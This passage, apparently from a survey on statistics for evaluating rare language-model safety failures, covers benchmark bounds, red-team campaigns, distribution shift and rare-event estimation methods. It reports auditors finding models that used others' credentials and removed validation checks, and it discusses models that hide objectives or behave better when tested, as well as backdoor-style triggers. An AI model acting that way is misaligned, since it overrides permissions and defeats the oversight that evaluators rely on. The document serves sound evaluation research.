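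Kaur's two regimes arise because testers can run only a limited number of trials, N. A clean result can reach the threshold only when the failure rate exceeds about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and only a twofold update, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Above it, testers can calculate a sufficient sample size before they begin. Below it, no clean result within the budget can reach the threshold, and Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

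The word "impossibility" in Kaur's theorem needs some care because the boundary depends on the testing budget. A developer with an automatic judge could run 10 million short prompts, which would lower the boundary to 1.4 in 10 million. Writing 10 million prompts that are even roughly independent would be harder. A stricter judge can also move a kind of harm across the boundary, because counting borderline answers as failures raises the failure rate being measured.

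The choice of hypotheses also limits what the test can show. When the test compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold towards 0.5%. But nobody would accept a model that helps with one in every 200 requests for a biological weapon. The formula only compares the two rates chosen, and whether the lower one is acceptable is a separate judgement.

Kaur also compares a test with no failures to a test with one. When failure rates are low, the single failure is stronger evidence. In the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54, a bigger change than a test with no failures makes. As the rates fall further, one failure comes close to doubling the odds, while a test with no failures barely changes them. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, a test with no failures is the stronger evidence and divides the odds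 by nearly 14. Kaur presents this as a point in favour of benchmarks, which it partly is. But at those rates a single failure also lowers the odds, dividing them by almost 7, because the worse model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts.

### Eight test suites

Kaur then applies the formulas to eight widely used test suites, which contain from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven of them are long enough to support a claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time. That claim requires 299 prompts without a failure, because a model that really fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. For a rate of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 prompts, more than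 140 times as many as the largest suite contains.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one model. If the older model fails on 1% of prompts and the newer on 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the largest suite, the chance is 59%. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

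Kaur's audit uses only the length of each suite, and its failure rates are assumptions anchored to published estimates, which are sparse. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges these limitations but defends the comparison on the grounds that people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim. The broad conclusion that the suites are long enough for failure rates around 1% and far too short for 0.01% would hold despite quite large errors in the assumptions.

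### Searching for failures

A fixed list of prompts is a weak instrument for rare failures because almost none of the prompts would reveal one. A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers can do much better, and Kaur extends the formula to this case. Let q1 be the probability that a test procedure produces a failure if the model is unsafe, and q0 the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. When n independent runs of the procedure find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

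Λ = [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

Suppose a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to do the same for a failure rate of 0.1%. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, five unsuccessful campaigns cut the odds less than eightfold. If it would break 90% of both, any number of unsuccessful campaigns provides no information. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the procedure discriminates between acceptable and unsafe models, which neither the number of prompts nor the attackers' success rate measures.

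Kaur made up these percentages as illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a model known to have the fault the testers are looking for. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but hardly ever publish how often their procedures catch them. Measuring q0 requires a model known to be acceptable, but the purpose of the test was to find out whether a model is acceptable. Evaluation awareness adds another difficulty, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make the procedure look more discriminating than it is.

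OpenAI now uses other models to run searches of this kind. Its *How we measure alignment* explains that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, so the company gives "auditor agents" a large computing budget to vary tasks and environments, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. The audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that removed validation checks that blocked them. Each finding is useful even without an estimate of how often the failure happens, because it shows that the failure can happen. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret without knowing how often the auditors detect planted faults.

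A search helps show whether determined people or programs can find a failure, which is close to the worst-input guarantee. Unlike a random sample, it gives little evidence of how often ordinary users will run into one. A model could withstand a week of expert attack and still fail somewhere in a day's ordinary traffic.

### What counts as one trial

All these formulas assume independent trials, and test suites rarely consist of independent prompts. Authors typically write a modest number of templates and paraphrase each one many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

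1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% in place of 0.6%. If the model treated every member of a family alike, the 520 prompts would be worth 21, and the bound would be around 14%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

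Adaptive testing makes it even easier to miscount trials. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each written in response to the last answer, they count as one trial. Another independent trial would require a different expert or a fresh start. Kaur thinks this miscounting is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar confusion. Kaur's example is the model card that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023. The testers sampled five answers to each of 328 held-out prompts, and for four prompts, at least one answer was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore between 0.3% and 3.1% with 95% confidence. The card does not give the number of harmful answers. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five, so the rate per answer was anywhere from 0.2%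 to 1.2%. The rate per answer is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive answers.

The way testers combine repeated tries can change a result even more. An attack success rate is the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the distribution of harmful goals, the criteria for success and the conditions of the attack. Two rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them properly. Suppose every prompt in a test has an elicitation probability of 5%. A tester who tries each prompt once will report a success rate of about 5%, while one who tries each prompt 50 times and counts it as a success if any try works will report about 92% for the same model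 and prompts.

### When use differs from the test

A test with no failures bounds a model's failure rate only on the distribution that the test inputs came from. Suppose that one in 10,000 test inputs falls in a sparse region, such as questions in a rare dialect, and that the model fails on half of those inputs and never fails elsewhere. Its failure rate on the test distribution is one in 20,000. A test of 1,000 inputs will find no failures about 95% of the time, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which is correct for the test distribution. If a new product then attracts speakers of the dialect and the region grows to 2% of use, the failure rate rises to 1%, over three times the bound, even though the model hasn't changed.

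A larger test from the same distribution would help only indirectly. Testers would need about 60,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. With a million inputs, they would see about 50 and would accurately estimate the overall failure rate at around one in 20,000, but they couldn't infer the 1% rate from that figure. Someone who read the 50 failures might well notice that they were all in one dialect, so large tests are worth running for the examples they uncover as well as for the rate.

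If the testers had thought of the dialect beforehand, ten prompts in it would almost certainly have exposed the problem. More generally, they could divide inputs into groups and bound the failure rate in each. If every group has a failure rate below 1%, so does any mixture of the groups, whatever the proportions. With 1,000 groups, establishing all the bounds at once with 95% confidence would take roughly 990 trials per group with no failures, or nearly a million trials in total. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 10 billion trials. These bounds protect only against changes in the proportions of the groups someone listed, and only if the inputs within each group stay the same.

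Without an assumption about how the test and deployment distributions are related, a test that finds no failures provides no information about failures in deployment. Kaur proves this with a case in which all the failures lie in a region that the test distribution almost never produces and the deployment distribution almost always does. Real shifts are rarely so extreme, but the gap between tests and ordinary use is large. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real opening messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity score based on the words used, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real messages. On a score based on a neural network's representation of the sentences, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

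These distances need the same caution as the others that researchers have tried for text. The real messages also came mostly from ordinary users, so a list of attacks should look different from them. It would be more useful to compare the benchmarks with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Building one seems more urgent to Kaur than enlarging the benchmarks.

Developers' own tests have a related bias towards the familiar. OpenAI often writes a new fixed test after it finds a way that a model fails, then reruns the test on later models. This is a good way to catch old problems when they return, but past discoveries largely determine the test distribution, so it is unlikely to include a sparse region that no one has come across. Outside evaluators have the same worry. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI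 systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that several of the laws and voluntary frameworks that ask for safety evidence presume proof that a model has no hidden objectives, will resist the early stages of a loss of control, and has only bounded catastrophic capabilities. Developers mostly respond with behavioural tests, which examine only a model's outputs.

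Seth and Sankarapu call the mismatch the audit gap. They define it by comparing, for each law or framework, the access to a model needed to produce the required evidence with the access that independent evaluators usually get. Their scale of access runs from sending the model prompts, through reading the developer's documentation and partial or full access to the model's internals, to having evaluators embedded by a state. They list 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments and discuss seven in detail. Evaluators have too little access to check everything in any of the seven. Singapore's AI Verify comes closest, because it breaks safety down into narrow properties that a test can measure. California's SB-53 falls furthest short. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it kept the claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed, but dropped that bill's requirement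 for a third party to assess safety.

Seth and Sankarapu say that the ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. Their main argument doesn't depend on the ratings. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it will produce the same test results as a model that never had the objective. In Kaur's notation, q1 equals q0, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a billion clean tests wouldn't change the odds that the model has the objective. In the less extreme case of a model that sometimes failed to hide its objective, tests would provide some evidence, but no one could say how much without knowing how good the concealment was.

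Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for narrower claims, including limits on bias and on robustness. This seems too generous for rare failures, because a bound on robustness also requires enough independent trials and a test distribution close to actual use. Without these, the evidence can fall short of the claim even if the model has no hidden objective. For example, 2,000 prompts without a failure cannot certify a failure rate below one in a million, because the upper bound they support is about 1,500 times higher.

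One objection is that aviation and medicine also rely on tests combined with a structured safety argument. The reply is that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions these products can encounter. A general-purpose language model has no comparable limits on its inputs.

Seth and Sankarapu propose supplementing behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. One method is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But researchers have to train and test probes on a finite sample of deceptive answers, so rare events and distribution shift are problems for probes too. Seth and Sankarapu consider this kind of worry the strongest objection to their plan, so they would require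 a probe's results to agree with evidence from disabling parts of the model and from comparing it before and after safety training. They think regulators should ask developers for narrower claims if independent evaluators cannot reproduce such evidence.

### Anthropic's recommendations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) notes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Such a claim is only as sound as the tests. By Kaur's figures, reliably detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would also take several thousand independent prompts per model.

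Safety is often measured by how often a model refuses, but a model that turned away everyone who mentioned suicide would get a perfect score and leave people in a crisis without help. Anthropic therefore defines a safety evaluation by whether the response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, including harm the user does not intend, as when someone asks for the right dose of a drug. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic wants developers to state the question before they build the test, to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful help, and to separate tests that observe behaviour from tests of whether a particular change caused it. It also recommends fresh and varied test data, because a model may have seen published questions in training.

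Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. In its example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks innocent alone. One AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers, so every run can develop differently, and a single bad answer fails the whole conversation. Such a test can reach situations that no fixed list contains. However, it requires many responses for each independent trial, since a thousand ten-turn conversations supply at most a thousand independent trials. The model that plays the user also has its own training distribution, so the test may miss things that model rarely produces.

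The recommendations on grading and reporting matter most for interpreting a test with no failures. Automatic judges can pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, and they tend to favour longer responses. Anthropic therefore wants developers to check these judges against human experts, and to describe the test set-up in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, lists reporting uncertainty among the company's three priorities, so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise. For a test with no failures, developers could simply print 3/n beside the zero. Few publish the numbers readers would need to calculate it themselves. In a preliminary review of nine reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials.

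## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If a model gives no unsafe answers in a test, the rule of three gives the same upper bound on the failure rate whether the true rate is one in ten thousand or one in ten billion, because counting failures doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. Anyone who can read the model's next-token probabilities can measure this more finely by calculating how likely a particular bad answer is, even if the model never produces it.

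Suppose an unsafe answer is four tokens long, and the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it. Their product is 0.00009, so the model would give this answer about once in 11,000 tries. Calculating this takes one run of the model, while estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of answers. This is only a lower limit on the input's elicitation probability, since the model could give the same dangerous information in other words. But it gives testers a graded signal even for prompts on which the model has never failed.

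### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the risk from many more queries. Much of the risk in use tends to come from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will contain more extreme ones. To forecast how extreme, they turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

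ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a probability of 1% has −1.5, and a probability of 50% has 0.4. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the score that about one query in n should exceed, and reversing the formula for ψ turns that score back into a probability.

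The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. If the maximum of the scores tends towards the Gumbel family, the line is approximately right for high enough scores. Jones and colleagues argue for this family by analogy with how regularly a language model's loss falls during training. That analogy is loose, and the line's often fitting in practice is better evidence for using it.

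The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the log of the riskiest query's elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−8, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from −8 to −6, and would shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore 10^−4.5 for the riskiest query in 10,000, about 10^−3.4 for the riskiest in 100,000, and 10^−1.4, or nearly 4%, for the riskiest in 100 million.

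The same forecast gives the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

For 100 million queries, the example works out as follows.

| Queries, from the riskiest down | Elicitation probability, at least | Expected failures, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.04 |
| next 9 | 1.3% | 0.11 |
| next 90 | 0.29% | 0.26 |
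| next 900 | 0.042% | 0.38 |
| next 9,000 | 0.0032% | 0.28 |
| next 90,000 | 0.0001% | 0.09 |
| next 900,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to about 1.2 expected failures, which makes the chance of at least one failure about 69% or more. Nearly two thirds of the expected failures come from queries that would each fail less than once in a thousand tries. A developer who removed the hundred riskiest queries would therefore still face a substantial risk. (The example extrapolates from 1,000 queries to 100 million, much further than the factor of a thousand that Jones and colleagues tested.)

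In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. For each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, they computed the probability that the model would answer each query with one particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

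When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, the average error for the riskiest query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Larger tests reduced the average error, which in forecasts for 10,000 queries fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

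Forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to −log p for the whole test sample, was too low 72% of the time. It may do worse because its forecast for the extreme queries depends mostly on the many ordinary ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is.

A more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but a later query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, with 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. On single questions, the straight line's average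 error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. When they combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

The extrapolation assumes that the ten highest test scores already lie on the line that much rarer queries will follow. Small errors grow as the line is extended further. If the riskiest 0.1% in the example began at 10^−6.5 instead of 10^−6, a factor of three lower, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall by a factor of eight. The test queries and later queries must also come from the same distribution. The experiments ensured this by drawing both from one pool.

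### Searching for inputs or modelling activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier posed a more tightly defined problem, which they called low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's next token is a particular target token when the inputs come from an exactly specified distribution. They always took the model's most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The target tokens were ordinary ones, but their true frequencies could be measured, which is rarely possible for real safety failures.

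Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and English words in random order. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true frequency of each output token. They picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to roughly 65,000 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually never produce the target token.

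One kind of method they tried was importance sampling. It uses the same reweighting as the importance weighting of learning theory, except that the tester can choose which distribution q to sample from. If p is the original distribution, the failure rate is

the average, over inputs x drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if x causes a failure, otherwise 0).

Suppose q raises the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to one half, and raises the probability of every failing sample by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of two in a million. If 50 of 100 samples fail, the estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million, which is the true rate. Plain sampling would need several million samples to do as well.

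Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. Independent-token sampling raises the probability of tokens that, according to the model's gradients, push it towards the target. The Metropolis–Hastings version changes an input one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs close to producing the target, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. Both methods have to find some inputs that produce the target.

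Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model will produce a target token without having to find an input that triggers it. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations or output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler of Wu and Hilton's two versions fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better version splits each activation vector into a part along one important direction and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

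Importance sampling performed best. The table compares the methods' average losses (lower is better) with that of the best single constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation, normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
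| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On this scale, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. So even the best methods were often far off. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

Importance sampling works only if its search finds the inputs that account for most of the probability. Wu and Hilton describe a case in which it must fail. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Activation extrapolation could succeed in this case, but it assumes that the parts it recombines are independent. With many more samples, its estimates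 improved but levelled off before becoming as accurate as importance sampling's, which suggests that the assumption was wrong for these models.

How much importance sampling outperforms the other methods depends partly on how the estimates are scored. Its estimates were sometimes zero, which would have given an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to known probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real safety assessment. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

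Parulekar and Liu also replace the independence assumption with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion might consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method discards the activations furthest from the target, copies the others and varies the copies. It generally did better than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that may be useful for catastrophic risks.

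### Sampling from a less safe version

In Wu and Hilton's setting, the input is random and the output is a single token. Assistants write long answers, and the answer to the same request varies between tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds the request fixed and applies importance sampling to the answers.

Testing only one answer per request can miss rare failures. In one experiment, five open models received 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The judge's false alarms could account for some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer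 in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe.

Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with fewer samples by making a less safe version of the model. They find the direction in which the model's internal activations differ, on average, between harmful and harmless requests, and remove part of the activations' component along that direction as the model runs, so that it refuses less often. To keep the altered model closer to the original, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or let the original take over after the first few tokens. They run an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to choose the combination of settings expected to give estimates that vary least. The altered model then writes the answers, a judge marks the harmful ones, and they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original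 model divided by its probability under the altered one.

The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it needed about 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also needed fewer samples to estimate how often two models flattered users or made up facts, and the reduction was largest when the behaviour was rare.

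Angell and colleagues had nothing reliable to check their estimates of very rare failures against. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and they left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request five times in a trillion. That estimate may be right, but 10,000 answers are too few to confirm it.

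The method assumes that the less safe model produces every kind of failure the original does, often enough to be sampled. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer with a probability of one in a million and another with a probability of four in a million. The less safe model gives the first kind half the time but the second no more often than the original does. A thousand samples from it would almost always contain only the first kind and give an estimate of one in a million, when the true rate is five in a million. About one run in 250 would include the second kind and give an estimate around 200 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but someone who does only one run would probably underestimate the risk.

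*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Yang, Mittal and colleagues also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful answers to build and tune the altered model, and that these may be too rare to collect. Their method instead adjusts the model's weights step by step, using a smooth score that rises as the model gets closer to the unwanted event. It limits the adjustment when a few samples start to dominate the estimate.

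Yang and colleagues tested this method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, which they chose because they could estimate the probabilities independently. For events in which particular tokens appear, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters. To apply the method to a failure such as an agent deleting important data, researchers would need to write a good smooth score for that failure, and it is unclear how easy that would be.

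Other methods avoid building an altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a score to bias sampling towards unusual answers, changing them piece by piece. Yang and colleagues report that this approach found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, which removes the mismatch between two models. They periodically shift their effort towards half-finished answers that look more likely to end in a failure. This method still depends on recognising a dangerous answer early, which would be difficult if its first half looked ordinary.

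### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe variant of the model, but it measures failures in a series of blends between the two. Before turning its scores into probabilities, a language model has a number for each possible token, called a logit. The blended model uses

α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe logits),

so α = 0 gives the less safe variant and α = 1 gives the original. The tester samples answers at several values of α where failures are common enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate, and extends it to α = 1. If the blended model failed 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the line would predict 0.1% at 0.8 and 0.01% for the original model. A few hundred answers at each blend could give a rough estimate of a rate that plain sampling would need tens of thousands to measure.

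A straight line is a reasonable first guess for how the log-probability of a harmful answer changes with α. Blending the logits makes the log-probability of any single answer linear in α if we ignore normalization, the step that makes the token probabilities add up to one. Adding up the probabilities of many harmful answers bends the line one way, and normalizing at each token bends it the other way, but the two effects may not cancel.

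Logit path extrapolation was tested by its developers on Qwen 3 4B and a variant with its refusal direction removed. The test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, split by whether it ever complied in 100,000 tries. Logit path extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling to separate the two groups equally well. It also outperformed an importance-sampling method that drew every answer from the fully altered variant.

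This saving applies to ranking requests by risk, which is easier than measuring the risk. The ranking would be unchanged if every estimate were a hundred times too low. The comparison with importance sampling was also somewhat unfair to Angell and colleagues' method, which tunes the altered model to stay close to the original, because the developers' version omitted that tuning.

The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight where failures are too rare to count. This assumption could fail if the two models failed in different ways. Suppose the less safe variant complies with a request, while the original refuses but occasionally reveals the same information when explaining why. Outright compliance would become steadily rarer as the blends got closer to the original, and the extrapolated line would predict almost no failures there. The leaks might be rare at every blend the tester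 sampled, so they would hardly affect the fitted line even if they made up most of the original model's failures.

### Inputs outside the sample

Angell and colleagues also found that an estimate for one request reveals little about similar ones. They had Grok 3 reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Rewording often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. Direct sampling also showed a large effect. With 100 answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

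They then tried to forecast the risk from unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts were accurate when based on 30% of the rewordings and checked against the rest. But the split was random, so nearly every query in the rest was presumably a rewording of a request that was also in the test. Also, if no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the formula forecasts zero risk for any number of new queries.

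The straight line that Jones and colleagues fit can forecast values above the test maximum only by extending the trend among the test queries. Suppose one query in 100,000 falls in a sparse region where the model nearly always fails, and all the others follow a smooth curve of low elicitation probabilities. A test of 900 queries would miss the region 99% of the time, and the line fitted to its ten highest scores would then not reflect it. At least one of the next 90,000 queries would have a 59% chance of falling in the region. The forecast could then be wrong by many orders of magnitude, even though the test and later queries came from the same distribution.

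The published experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem. In the misuse experiments, one model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, so they probably varied more smoothly than real traffic, which mixes languages, tasks and kinds of user. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may put models to new uses. They suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would make the test queries more like real ones, but the first query of a new kind could still arrive before the forecast is updated.

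Wu and Hilton suggest a more ambitious way to include inputs nobody has thought of. Testers could define a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, however small, and then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. They have in mind a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that random inputs could not cause one by accident.

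If a model misbehaved only when a message began with a certain five-token phrase, and the broad distribution picked tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 100,000, the phrase would turn up once in 10^25 messages. Researchers have checked these methods only on events at least about 10^16 times more common. A distribution closer to ordinary language would make natural phrases more likely but strange ones even rarer. Importance sampling could still estimate the probability if the model's scores rose gradually as a message came closer to the phrase. If the phrase had no effect until all five tokens were correct, the scores could not guide the search, and the estimate would most likely be zero.

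## Experiments on models whose training data is fully known

To learn why a model fails on rare inputs, and not just how often, researchers would like to add some examples to its training data, remove others and see what changes. They can't do this with a frontier model, because pretraining costs too much to repeat and outsiders mostly don't know what the data contains. If such a model solves an unusual problem, it may have combined familiar skills in a new way, or the same problem may have been in its training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes this uncertainty as a serious obstacle to testing pretrained models.

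With small models, researchers can know exactly what the training data contains. They write a program that generates all of the data, train a model on it from random starting weights, and test the model on inputs they know were not in the data.

### Letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used this approach to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each puzzle gives a short string of letters and the operations to apply to it. F1 shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Given APPL, F1 and F2, the model should write NCCY, note that F2 remains, and answer CCYN.

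The table gives the share of puzzles that the models got completely right, including the intermediate step.

| Training data | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of operation pairs | The same pairs | 100% |
| Three of the four possible pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01% |
| Only F1 followed by F1 | F1 followed by F2 | 0% |
| Only F1 followed by F1 | F2 followed by F2 | 0% |
| Strings of four letters | Strings of two, three, five or six letters | 0% |

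No learner could have passed the tests in which F2 was new, because nothing in the training data showed what F2 meant. The test on the fourth pair, F2 followed by F2, is more informative because the model had already practised both operations in both positions. It wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but then nearly always gave the wrong answer.

The model answered wrongly because, in its training data, F1 always came second whenever F2 came first. The rules "apply the operation named" and "after F2, apply F1" therefore fit the data equally well, which is a very small example of underspecification. Zhao and colleagues found that the models used the most similar sequence from training instead. They trace the few correct answers to strings such as ANAN, for which F1 and F2 happen to give the same result. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about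 0.006%, so coincidence could account for all of the 0.01%.

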